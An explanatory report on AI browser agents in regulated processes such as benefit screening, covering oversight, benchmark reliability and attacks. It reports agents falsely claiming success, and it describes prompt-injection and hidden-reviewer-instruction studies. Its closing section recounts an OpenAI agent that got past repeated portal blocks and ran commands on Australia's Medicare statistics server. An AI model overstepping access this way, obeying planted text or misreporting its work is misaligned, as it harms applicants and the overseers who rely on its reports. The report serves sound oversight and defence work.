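# Web-operating AI agents and human review in regulated processes

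## What does a web-operating agent do in a regulated process?

A web-operating agent is an AI system that uses a browser to read and act on web pages, pursuing a goal over many steps. It signs in to sites, opens pages and uploaded documents, fills in forms and presses buttons, as an office worker would. A regulated process is a procedure in which the law, or the binding rules of a supervised institution, sets the steps, who decides, what records are kept or how decisions can be appealed. Examples include welfare benefit claims, credit applications and the ethical review of research.

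Public agencies have practical reasons to try automation here. In the United States, Medicaid (public health cover for people on low incomes) and SNAP (federal food assistance) will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks from 2027. Some of the extra work is going to AI instead of government staff, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). States also have a financial motive, because their share of SNAP's costs will depend on their payment error rates, according to Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026).

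A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 housing-benefit applications a year through a web portal, or about 40 per working day. A web-operating agent opens each file, compares the documents with the rules and marks the file "eligible" or "ineligible". Must a person look at each file before that mark takes effect?

### The agent's cycle

Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, describe the agent's work as a sequence of decisions. At step t the agent has an instruction i and an observation o_t of the current page. A policy π, in practice a large language model with some software around it, picks the next action a_t:

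a_t ~ π( · | i, o_t, all earlier actions, all earlier observations)

The browser executes the action, the site changes state, the agent receives a new observation, and the cycle repeats. The few available actions are clicking an element, typing text, going to an address, and switching tabs. The history in the formula is important in casework because a figure from a payslip has to remain available several pages later, when the agent chooses the mark.

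An observation can be a screenshot, the page's code, or both. The code is usually either the DOM, the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, or the accessibility tree, a slimmer version that browsers prepare for screen readers. A screenshot misses whatever the page hides, such as the options in a closed drop-down list. The DOM includes those options, but also a lot of irrelevant detail. Lù and colleagues calculate that a 20-step task could cost roughly $40 when the tree runs to a million tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies bill. At that rate, the agency's 10,000 files would cost $400,000 a year. This is an upper extreme, because a benefits portal will usually have much smaller pages and designers trim the tree before they pass it on.

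Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the feature that lets the company's Claude models operate a screen, describes how the model acts through a program on the customer's side. The model requests an action, such as a left click at certain coordinates, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another action or the loop reaches a cap on the number of rounds (ten in Anthropic's sample code). An institution that runs such an agent therefore controls the software between the model and the portal, and can have it refuse a click, log it or hold it until a person agrees.

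That last option is an approval gate, a point at which the agent must stop until a person authorises the next action. A model can request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Anthropic warns that a person must confirm each action individually, because a batch can complete a whole multistep operation in one round. Anthropic also says that Claude sometimes continues without checking that an action succeeded. OpenAI, which sells a comparable tool, tells developers to ask for approval before changes and to check the saved result before reporting success.

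### One application, click by click

Suppose the agency's rules limit a household of three to an average income of 2,400 a month, calculated from the last three payslips. The agent has signed in with credentials the agency stored for it, and the queue of new files is on the screen.

1. The agent clicks the top file. The form shows three people, a rent of 890 and an average monthly income of 2,370. (1 action)
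2. It clicks the "Documents" tab, which lists an identity card, a tenancy agreement and a PDF of three payslips. (1 action)
3. It opens the identity card, compares the name and date of birth with the form, and closes the card. (2 actions)
4. It opens the tenancy agreement, scrolls to the rent and the signatures, and closes the agreement. (3 actions)
5. It opens the payslips, zooms in on the small print of the first, scrolls to the second and then the third, and closes the PDF. The amounts are 2,310, 2,310 and 2,490. (5 actions)
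6. It clicks the "Assessment" tab, opens the list of results and picks "eligible". (3 actions)
7. It clicks the box for reasons and types that the average income is 2,370, below the limit, and that the documents are complete. (2 actions)
8. It clicks "Save" and looks at the page again to confirm that the portal stored the mark. (1 action)

That makes 18 actions, not counting the observations between them. Only the click on "Save" changes the agency's record, assuming the portal does not save entries automatically, as some do. Over a year the agent performs 180,000 actions, 10,000 of which are saves, so an approval gate before "Save" would cover every change to a record while interrupting the agent once per file.

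The third payslip is above the limit although the average is below it. An agent that compared only the latest month with the limit would mark this household "ineligible", even though every click worked. Operating the portal and applying the rule are separate skills. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It sorts browser work into 37 elementary interactions, treats reasoning such as counting as a separate operation, and finds small agents uneven across both. In benefits work, reasoning errors can harm applicants. Axios reports that people can be removed from programmes they qualify for because of a small discrepancy, such as slightly different incomes on two aid applications.

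### Why use a browser at all?

Software has filled in forms for decades without AI. A scripted robot repeats a fixed sequence of steps, such as finding a named field, entering a value and pressing a button. It is cheap and predictable, but it breaks when someone redesigns the page. An API (application programming interface) avoids pages altogether. One program sends another a structured request, such as "set the status of file 4127 to eligible", and gets back a structured answer or an error code.

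An API is normally the better engineering choice for a well-maintained system, but many institutions don't have one. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) gives form-heavy workflows as an example of useful work behind browser pages with no public API. Microsoft says the same of older business systems and adds that vendors change their portals without warning. An agent that rereads the page at each step can, in principle, find the "Save" button after it has moved. This mechanism is plausible, though Microsoft has an interest in the claim because it sells this adaptability as a feature of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents.

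Microsoft's showcase is Graebel, a company that handles employee relocations. Graebel's platform had no API, and earlier automation was too rigid to handle requests that arrived as free-form emails. Its agent now reads the emails, checks them against business rules, operates the platform through its screens and passes exceptions to people. Microsoft says the agent is live and has reduced manual work, but gives no error rate. Graebel's relocation orders are also private business and carry no statutory right of appeal.

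Lù and colleagues point out that APIs usually offer a narrower range of actions than web pages do, and that an agent with a powerful API key can bypass password prompts and two-factor authentication. A browser agent that signs in under an ordinary clerk's account at least faces the same checks as the clerk. Some tasks don't require access to the case file. For example, Code for America, a non-profit, is building a SNAP policy tool with Anthropic that answers caseworkers' questions through a direct connection to policy sources.

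An agent's flexibility can be a drawback in a regulated process because, unlike a script, it may act differently when given the same page twice. Nava's *How to adapt agentic AI for caseworkers* advises regular retesting for this reason. An agent could in theory mark two households differently even if their papers were identical.

### The stages, and which of them are hard to undo

A benefit claim passes through roughly seven stages. Other regulated processes use different names for the stages or merge some of them, but the order is much the same.

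| Stage | In the housing-benefit example | Effect on the record | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The portal receives the form and uploads | Writes a new file | Easy, though a wrong filing date can cost the applicant money |
| Completeness check | Are all the required papers there? | Reads; writes if it requests missing papers | Easy |
| Eligibility screening | Do household and income fit the limits? | Reads, then writes the mark | Easy until the mark triggers something |
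| Substantive assessment | Weighing irregular income or a shared tenancy; calculating the amount | Reads; writes a draft | Easy while it remains a draft |
| Determination | Grant or refusal | Writes, with legal effect | Hard: takes a formal correction or an appeal |
| Notice | A letter tells the applicant the result | Sends information outside the agency | Nobody can unsend it; a second letter can correct it |
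| Appeal | The applicant contests the result | Reads the old file; writes a new result | Hard, and slow |

Screening means checking an application for completeness, eligibility or evident problems before the determination, which settles the case. The agency's agent officially only screens, but whether that is true depends on what the portal does after the agent clicks "Save". An "ineligible" mark is advice if the file then goes to a caseworker who decides, but it is the determination if the portal automatically turns every such mark into a refusal letter overnight. Suppliers do not always distinguish screening from determination. Microsoft's *Use Copilot Studio to create a benefit eligibility agent*, for example, describes automating eligibility decisions by applying policy rules to applicants' data.

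Correcting a wrong entry also may not undo its consequences. A supervisor can overwrite a wrong mark in seconds, but a tenant who missed two months' rent in the meantime may already have lost the flat. In a real case that predates web-operating agents, Arkansas used an algorithm to determine home-care benefits under Medicaid. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued over it, told Axios that the system reduced the hours of care for which people qualified.

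### Whose agent is it?

The housing-benefit agent belongs to the institution and checks claims as part of the institution's examination. An applicant, or someone helping an applicant, can also use an agent, possibly identical software, to prepare and submit a claim. The institution still has to examine what that agent submits.

The best-documented public deployment of 2026 helps applicants, although public employees operate it. Nava, a public benefit corporation, built a form-filling assistant with the Children and Families Commission of Riverside County, California, whose caseworkers help families apply for benefits. Route Fifty's *How an AI agent can help caseworkers maintain the ‘human relationship’* (2025) explains how it works. A caseworker enters the client's name and the web address of the application. The agent searches the county's case-management system and other databases for matching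 data, fills in the fields and lists those it could not complete. The caseworker corrects the form and submits it. Many of these forms also include a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out, so a person has to be there anyway. Route Fifty reported in March that about a dozen staff took part in the pilot's second phase. By late August, Nava (2026) had finished the pilot, in which caseworkers used the tool with real families.

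Propel asks whether agents that work for applicants without a caseworker in between should submit SNAP applications, or monitor payroll data and report changes to the state. It notes that states lack specific guidance on the role of agents.

Neither Riverside nor Graebel has an agent that decides who may receive a public benefit. The housing-benefit agency therefore goes beyond both deployments, though it combines existing parts: a commercial browser agent, a portal and a set of rules.

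### How much does a person do?

Human oversight means the arrangements by which people monitor, correct and stop a system. It comes in degrees, and for the 10,000 applications the degree depends on what happens around the click on "Save".

Under case-by-case review, a person examines each case before the agent's result takes effect. A caseworker opens the file, checks the payslips and approves or changes the agent's mark, 40 times a day. The Riverside assistant works this way, labeling the source of each entry and asking for a review before submission. Nava found that when the tool asked for approval too often, caseworkers risked accepting its suggestions by default out of fatigue, so more requests did not necessarily mean more control. The designers therefore limited interruptions to specific gaps, such as a missing income figure.

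Under supervision with power to intervene, nobody has to examine every file. A supervisor might watch the queue and open a sample of files, and the agent's marks would take effect at the end of each day unless the supervisor halted or corrected them. The supervisor needs working controls, like the buttons in Nava's tool that stop the agent or take over its browser. It is just as important that the supervisor be alerted to the right cases. Microsoft's preview documentation for Copilot Studio's computer-use tool describes a "human supervision" setting that emails a reviewer when the agent detects potentially harmful instructions, and stops the run if nobody answers in time. This setting would not flag a miscalculated average income, because it contains no harmful instruction. Microsoft adds that a reviewer who did not start the run probably cannot see its activity, and so cannot properly judge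 the request.

Without review or supervision, the agent saves its mark, the portal sends the letter, and staff look at the file only if the applicant complains. Current technology already permits this. Microsoft recommends its tool mainly for agents that work in the background without user interaction, and in its sample instructions for an invoice task, it tells the agent to submit the form without confirmation. The tool left preview in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*.

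An agency can also mix the degrees within one process, for example by letting "eligible" marks through under supervision while a caseworker reviews every "ineligible" one. Local law may require meaningful human involvement, which means that the person taking part in the decision is informed and able to change the outcome. A caseworker who releases 40 marks a day without opening a payslip would be doing case-by-case review in name only.

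## How reliably do agents complete work in a browser?

How closely people need to check the housing-benefit agent depends partly on how often it gets a file wrong. Microsoft gives no error rate for Graebel's agent, so the best evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers give different agents the same tasks and score them in the same way. The best scores of 2026 range from about 20% to more than 80%, depending on the length of the tasks and the definition of success.

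### Long tasks in office software

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The researchers built 31 websites, including a bank, an email service and portals for insurance claims and visa applications, so that they could control each site's contents and inspect them afterwards. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow a written guideline, pick the right amount out of messy receipts, find the employee's details in an earlier report, react to an email that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency before submitting the claim.

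After each run, the evaluation compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, about 27 per task. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint the agent passed, while the binary score counts only fully completed tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, with a partial score of 49.5%.

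A benefits office needs the binary score, because one wrong mark makes a file wrong even if the rent and household size are right. If a company quotes a partial-credit score for a newer model, it should be compared with the partial-credit figure of 54.8%, not the binary figure of 20.6%. The agents being compared also need to have the same tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) let its agent type commands directly into the operating system as well as click, whereas agents in the main official results typically rely on clicking and typing on the screen.

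Success fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. The agents dropped constraints from the instructions, missed information that arrived late, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. Clicking was rarely the problem. They spent less than 7% of their activity noticing and fixing their own mistakes.

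Claude Opus 4.8 does far better on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, scoring 83.5%. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks, and the original OSWorld tasks took a person about two minutes each. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.0% in *Computer-use leaderboards*, a compilation of published results by the company Yutori.

A simple housing-benefit file takes 18 actions, closer to the original OSWorld's average of about 30 than to the 300 or more that leading agents need in *OSWorld 2.0*. The 20.6% is therefore probably too low for such a file. It also dates from June, and companies have released newer models since. But some files resemble the harder tasks. If a self-employed applicant has irregular income, shares a tenancy and sends a correction while the agent is working, the agent has to reconcile conflicting documents and notice the update. Agents did worst at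 this kind of work.

### Live websites

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 public websites. *BrowserForge* (2026) lists results on it from 22.8% for a small research agent to 78.7% for the agent Navigator. Another AI model, WebJudge-7B, graded the agents, and AI graders can make mistakes. *WebForge* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o, an older model, agreed with human graders only 68% of the time when judging agents' work. That figure doesn't apply to WebJudge-7B, but it is a reason to check who did the grading before relying on a live-web score.

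A larger test, WebRetriever, has 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. According to *WebFovea* (2026), its central finding is that successful navigation is not enough to predict whether an agent will complete the task. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) measured the two separately. On a shopping site, Claude's computer-use agent found the right place in 98.9% of runs but finished the task in only 82.8%. On a housing site, it found the right place in 82.8% of runs and finished in 79.4%, so most failures came before it found the right place. OpenAI's agent finished the task in 66.7% of runs on the housing site and 89.4% on a mail site, so an agency can't assume that a good score on one portal will hold on another.

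An agent still has work to do after it reaches the right page. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested ten agents built on small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 369 tasks across 65 replica websites. The best agent completed 54.7% of the tasks, and none got more than 47% of the counting steps right. That is discouraging for a job that involves averaging payslips, although larger commercial models would probably do better.

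### Administrative work and obedience to rules

The closest match to a regulated process is *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on American hospital administration. The researchers built replicas of a patient-record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. They worked with practising administrators to write 135 tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment in advance or appealing against a refusal to pay. The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks in total, and an agent succeeds at a task only if it passes all of that task's subtasks.

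Claude Opus 4.6, working through Anthropic's computer-use tool, completed the most tasks, 36.3%. GPT-5.4 had the highest subtask score, 82.8%. Claude completed 73.3% of the equipment orders, which follow a fairly standard routine, but only 25.0% of the appeals and denials. It completed 96.5% of the subtasks that involved retrieving information, compared with 61.3% of those that required clinical or operational judgement.

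Bedi and colleagues read the failed runs and found that agents often forgot details from earlier pages, avoided downloading and uploading documents, and seldom went back when a later form required something they had missed. General guidance on how the portals work improved the results, and so did training. An open-source model that practised on 100 of the tasks completed 40% of the other 35, a gain of 23 percentage points. This result is preliminary because there were only 35 test tasks, but it suggests that an agency could improve an agent by preparing it for the agency's portal. The tasks cover only the hospital's side of the process, so no agent decided whether to approve a request, as an insurer would.

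An agent can also finish a task by breaking a rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attached 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in business software. A policy might require the agent to ask before deleting a record, or forbid it from inventing missing data. The paper's measure, completion under policy, counts only tasks completed without a violation. Three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% under policy. Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with a single policy and 7.1% for those with five or more.

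All three agents ran on GPT-4o, so the absolute figures are out of date. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) also criticises most of the policies as shallow, such as those that require filling in fields in a certain order or forbid using the main search bar. It replaces them with requirements that need some judgement, like recognising a fake email address before entering it. The criticism is fair for safety research, but in a regulated process the order of steps can matter a lot, for example if a claimant must have a chance to send a missing document before the agency refuses the claim.

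Newer models still complete fewer tasks when some actions are prohibited. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks. The agents used structured software commands instead of web pages, so they did not have to read a screen. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 83.6%. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, the systems obeyed the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, compared with 82.1% on tasks without prohibitions.

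### Why average success is the wrong measure

An agent's average error rate over thousands of files doesn't predict how it will handle a particular applicant's file. The agency also can't tell from that average whether the errors are random or consistently affect the same kind of household.

Even a very good average per step can produce many bad files. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step spoils the file. A file with n steps then comes out right with probability pⁿ:

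| Success per step | 18 steps (a simple housing-benefit file) | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 83% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 97% |

At 99% per step, the agent would spoil about 1,650 of the agency's 10,000 files a year. At 99.9% it would spoil about 180.

Real agents don't fit this model exactly, because they sometimes correct a wrong step and their errors tend to cluster. The hospital tasks in *HealthAdminBench* have 12.6 subtasks on average, and GPT-5.4 completed 82.8% of subtasks. If its errors were independent, it would complete roughly 9% of tasks. It actually completed 36 of 135, or 27%, because its errors were concentrated in certain tasks.

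How failures cluster matters just as much when an agent repeats the same work. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts overall. If each attempt on every file has an independent 90% chance of success, the agent has a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a given file. But if one file in ten always fails and the rest always succeed, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the files.

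These two agents need different safeguards. If the errors are random, the agency could run each file twice and send it to a caseworker when the results differ. A second run won't catch fixed errors, because the agent repeats them. The failing tenth might be everyone who is paid weekly, in which case the agency would be treating a whole group wrongly. But once staff have identified the group, they can stop giving its files to the agent.

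### The same task, several times

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on the original OSWorld tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. For a large share of the tasks, then, one success would be weak evidence that the next attempt would succeed.

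Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of single attempts and completed 61.2% of the tasks in all three attempts. If its errors had been independent across attempts, it would have completed only 35% of the tasks all three times, so most of its failures came from tasks it failed consistently. Unclear instructions were part of the cause, as the share of tasks completed all three times rose to 67.3% when the researchers rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success.

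A natural way to try to make an agent more reliable is to remove the randomness from its model, so that it always picks the most probable next word. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried this on three smaller agents. It made two more reliable and one less reliable, and all three were still more likely to complete a task once than three times in a row.

Banerjee and colleagues also repeated their whole test three times. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% and passed 78.2% of the tasks in every round. It passed 480 tasks in both the second and third rounds, but 30 individual results changed between them, which an agency tracking only the total would have missed.

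Agents may be least reliable at recognising work they should hand over. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work outside the browser, includes cases that the agent should divert instead of processing as normal. Eleven of thirteen agents got none of these cases fully right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so for 11% of them. This is a problem for any plan that relies on the housing-benefit agent to handle ordinary files and pass unusual ones to a caseworker.

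*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes from consistent trajectories, the sequences of actions that lead to those outcomes, and notes that varying trajectories make compliance harder to audit. An agent that always fails has perfectly consistent outcomes, so accuracy has to be measured alongside consistency. For finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with more runs where mistakes have greater consequences. It keeps the measures separate and sets a minimum for each before testing begins, so that an institution can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results.

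### Failures that nobody sees

A failure is visible when the agent stops or reports that it hit an error or can't continue. A caseworker then picks up the file, and the applicant loses some time. In a silent failure, the portal shows a normal, completed file even though the agent saved a wrong value, saved nothing, or took an extra action.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim a success that didn't happen by comparing the final messages in 9,876 simulated customer-service runs with the state of the underlying database. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that the job was done. These false claims occurred in roughly one in ten of all airline and retail runs. In telecoms, they occurred in only 3% of failed runs. The simulated customer could check the result independently in telecoms,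 which may explain the difference, but one such setting isn't enough to prove it.

In a second test, coding agents handled personal apps. When they failed and explicitly reported a status, they reported "success" 75.8% of the time. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Neither test involved a browser, so the percentages indicate a risk for the housing-benefit agent but don't estimate its error rate.

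Using a second AI model to check the first one's work worked badly. Advani tried five models as judges with several different prompts. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one; guessing would score 0.5. No combination of model and prompt exceeded 0.65 in customer service, largely because confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple statistical classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83.

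Checking the records works better than checking the conversation. Banerjee and colleagues found that grading only an agent's replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points in the four systems they compared. In one run, the agent's reply, actions and order of steps all passed, but the agent had charged the customer twice. The error showed up only in the customer's loyalty balance, which was 310 points instead of 155.

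Empty search results are another source of silent errors. *SilentProbe* (2026) examined agents that search databases through APIs, where an unrecognised search term returns zero results instead of an error message. In 94 such cases, the agents tried a different term 11 times and never found the missing data. In 41% of the cases, the agent gave the user a false negative, such as saying that no matching records existed, and in 28% the answer contained no hedge. A search box on a web page can behave the same way. If the landlord register lists "14/2 Mill Road" and the agent searches for "Flat 2, 14 Mill Road", it may conclude that the tenancy doesn't exist.

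A separate program that reads each record back after the agent clicks "Save" would catch missing and duplicate entries, but not an incorrect "ineligible" mark that the agent saved as intended.

### The housing-benefit agent's errors

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants are ineligible, and the agent detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the 9,000 who are eligible. These rates are invented, and better than most of the benchmark results above.

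| | Marked "ineligible" | Marked "eligible" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually ineligible | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Actually eligible | 270 | 8,730 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,220 | 8,780 | 10,000 |

The agent is right in 96.8% of cases, but marking every applicant eligible would be right in 90%. Of the 1,220 applicants the agent flags, 270, or more than one in five, are entitled to the benefit. If the portal automatically refused everyone the agent flagged, 270 households a year would lose money they were owed.

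The proportion of wrong flags also depends on how many applicants are ineligible. If only 500 were, the same agent would flag 475 of them along with 285 eligible people, and 37.5% of its flags would be wrong. The agency therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from a supplier's error rates in another city alone, even if those rates are accurate.

The 50 ineligible applicants the agent passes are harder to find. A caseworker who reviewed every flagged file, about five a day, would never see them, and people who receive money by mistake have little reason to complain. A random sample of 200 passed files would contain about one such case on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

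### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these tests used the housing-benefit agency's rules. A benchmark needs a stable correct answer, but local rules differ between offices, change during the year and sometimes leave room for discretion. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that their hospital tasks don't capture changing insurer policies or the variety of real institutions. They also removed CAPTCHAs, second login steps and session timeouts, any of which can interrupt an agent in a working portal.

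The tests also contain few unusual files, because designers can include only the complications they think of, and the patients in *HealthAdminBench* are synthetic. A real office receives photographed payslips with a corner missing, tenancy agreements in other languages, and applications from households that fit no category on the form. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Computer Agent Arena* that fixed benchmarks are narrow and prone to contamination, which means that test tasks end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

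Testing how agents handle interface changes is difficult because those changes take time. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), researchers would have to repeat an experiment over long periods, during which the data on a live site may also change and make the expected answers wrong. An audit cited by *WebForge* found that 12% of a sample of live-web tasks expired within a year. Even small changes can make agents less reliable. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer's environment that did not affect the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

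Most of these scores also come from tests without hostile text planted in the pages, and none of them measures accuracy on research protocols. The agency would need its own test, in which the agent processes several hundred closed files, deliberately including rare types, several times each in a copy of the portal. It would have to repeat the test whenever the rules, the portal or the underlying model changed. Closed files are an imperfect answer key, though, because the caseworkers' recorded decisions may be wrong.

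## What can turn an agent away from its task?

The error rates above mostly come from tests in which nobody tried to mislead the agent. An applicant for housing benefit has a reason to try, because they gain if the agent picks "eligible". They also supply the payslips, tenancy agreements and letters that the agent reads. Prompt injection is text placed in a page or document that an AI system treats as an instruction, and one such sentence in an uploaded PDF could change the agent's choice.

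Agents also stray from their task when no one is attacking them, usually because something prevents them from reaching their goal. An OpenAI agent did this on an Australian government website in June 2026.

### Why a document can work as an instruction

In the formula for the agent's cycle, the agency writes the instruction i and the applicant writes much of the observation o_t, but the language model receives both as one sequence of text and images. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give priority to i. The trained model will tend to do so, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and user data separately, but language models have no equally firm separation.

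*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) explains that web agents take in everything on a page, including comments and advertisements, and can't reliably tell legitimate content from malicious. The researchers planted texts that looked like helpful notes on how to complete the agent's task, rather than orders to drop it.

This is awkward for a benefits office because honest applications contain such notes too. A tenant might write that the February payslip has a mistake and the employer's corrected version is on page three. The agent should take that into account, as a good caseworker would. A filter that removed everything resembling guidance would also remove such evidence.

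The history in the formula adds another risk. If the agent works through the day's 40 files in one session, text from the first file is still in its input when it marks the last one. The agency can prevent this fairly easily by starting a new session for each file.

### How often attacks succeed

*MMA-SafetyBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,083 attacked task runs. The researchers altered what the agent saw during ordinary tasks, for example by adding a forged system alert to a web page or an instruction to a résumé or receipt. On web pages, an attack succeeded if the model chose to click on the malicious element. On documents, it succeeded if the model's output did what the attacker wanted, such as including a false label.

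Attacks succeeded in 43.0% of web runs and 48.9% of document runs on average. Some of the original prompts told agents to handle pop-ups on their own, which could have made them too obedient. The researchers therefore repeated the test with neutral prompts, which told the model to treat what it saw as evidence, not as higher-priority instructions.

| Model | Web pages | Documents | Documents, neutral prompt |
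|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 51.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 58.0% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.5% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| SEED-1.8 | 62.5% | 79.0% | 74.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 22.0% | 28.0% | 39.0% |

Across all models and settings, which also included desktop, mobile and video tasks, the neutral prompt lowered the average only from 55.2% to 50.6%. Telling an agent not to obey documents is therefore a weak defence, but still worth doing.

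The web figures count intended clicks. The researchers did not check whether those clicks would have caused harm, so a portal might have blocked some of them. However, the success rate leaves out runs in which the agent accepted the false instruction but clicked in the wrong place, or gave up its real task. When Wang and colleagues included such runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate on desktop tasks rose from 42.6% to 79.0%. A benefits office would also have to count an abandoned file as a failure.

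The attackers in this test could see the agent's normal route through the task when they chose where to put the false content. A housing-benefit applicant would know less. But the researchers fixed each attack in advance and didn't adapt it to the model, whereas a persistent attacker could keep trying. The newer models released since then may do better.

Persuasion can also turn an agent away from its task. In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used confidence tricksters' methods, such as false urgency and forged identities, against five open-source agent frameworks, with GPT-4o as the default model. The tests covered shopping, job applications, travel planning, surveys and email. The attacks succeeded 67.5% of the time on average and more than 80% of the time with some strategies, such as posing as a trusted organisation. Shapira and colleagues reported success rates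 of 80–100% for nine kinds of harmful action against four agents, including OpenAI's Operator. Both studies used older systems, so their figures are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026.

All these percentages describe what happens once someone attacks. Suppose 1% of the agency's applicants, or 100 a year, plant an instruction, and 48.9% of the instructions work. About 49 files would get the mark the applicant wanted. In the earlier example, the agent passed 50 ineligible applicants through ordinary error, so attacks could nearly double that number if the attackers were people who would otherwise fail. Attacks can also become more common as applicants share wording that works, which doesn't happen with ordinary errors.

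### Hidden instructions to an AI reviewer

The closest parallel to an attack on the screening of research protocols comes from scientific publishing, where some reviewers use language models to assess papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites a *Nature* report that authors have already hidden instructions in their manuscripts asking for positive reviews. So at least some educated professionals will do this despite the risk to their reputations.

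Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences, with and without instructions hidden from human readers. A general request for a positive review raised the average score by about 0.35 points, to 7.21 out of 10, and barely changed the strengths and weaknesses the model listed. Repeating the request up to nine times made almost no difference.

Specific requests had a much larger effect. When the hidden text included an instruction to give the top score, the model gave 10 out of 10 in 30% of cases, a score it had never given otherwise. When the instruction was to list only one weakness, the model did so in 30% of reviews. The older GPT-4o-mini gave the top score to nearly 57% of papers and listed a single weakness in up to 81%, so newer models can be more resistant but still unsafe.

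In a research protocol, the equivalent of the one-weakness request would be a hidden instruction to report no missing documents or no risk to participants. A screening agent that obeyed would produce a clean, normal-looking report. A person who read the protocol itself would still notice a missing consent form, because the hidden text has no effect on people.

The model was also lenient without any attack. Of 500 papers that one conference had rejected, it rated 479 at or above Zhu and colleagues' threshold for acceptance, so it would be a poor screener even if an institution protected it from hidden instructions.

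### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal agent a harmless research question as part of an evaluation. The question was how much public money was spent on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), citing documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

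The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal held aggregate figures and was separate from the systems that process claims and payments, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026). The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, and the agent tried other methods.

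Eventually, the agent found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials, although Dinheiro Vivo lists credentials among the things the agent viewed.

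The breach took place on 18 June, US time. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it on 11 August while reviewing its models' earlier activity. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 30 days after discovering it, by emailing a public mailbox for reports of security flaws. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon. Information Age reports that it took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

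Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he criticised the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

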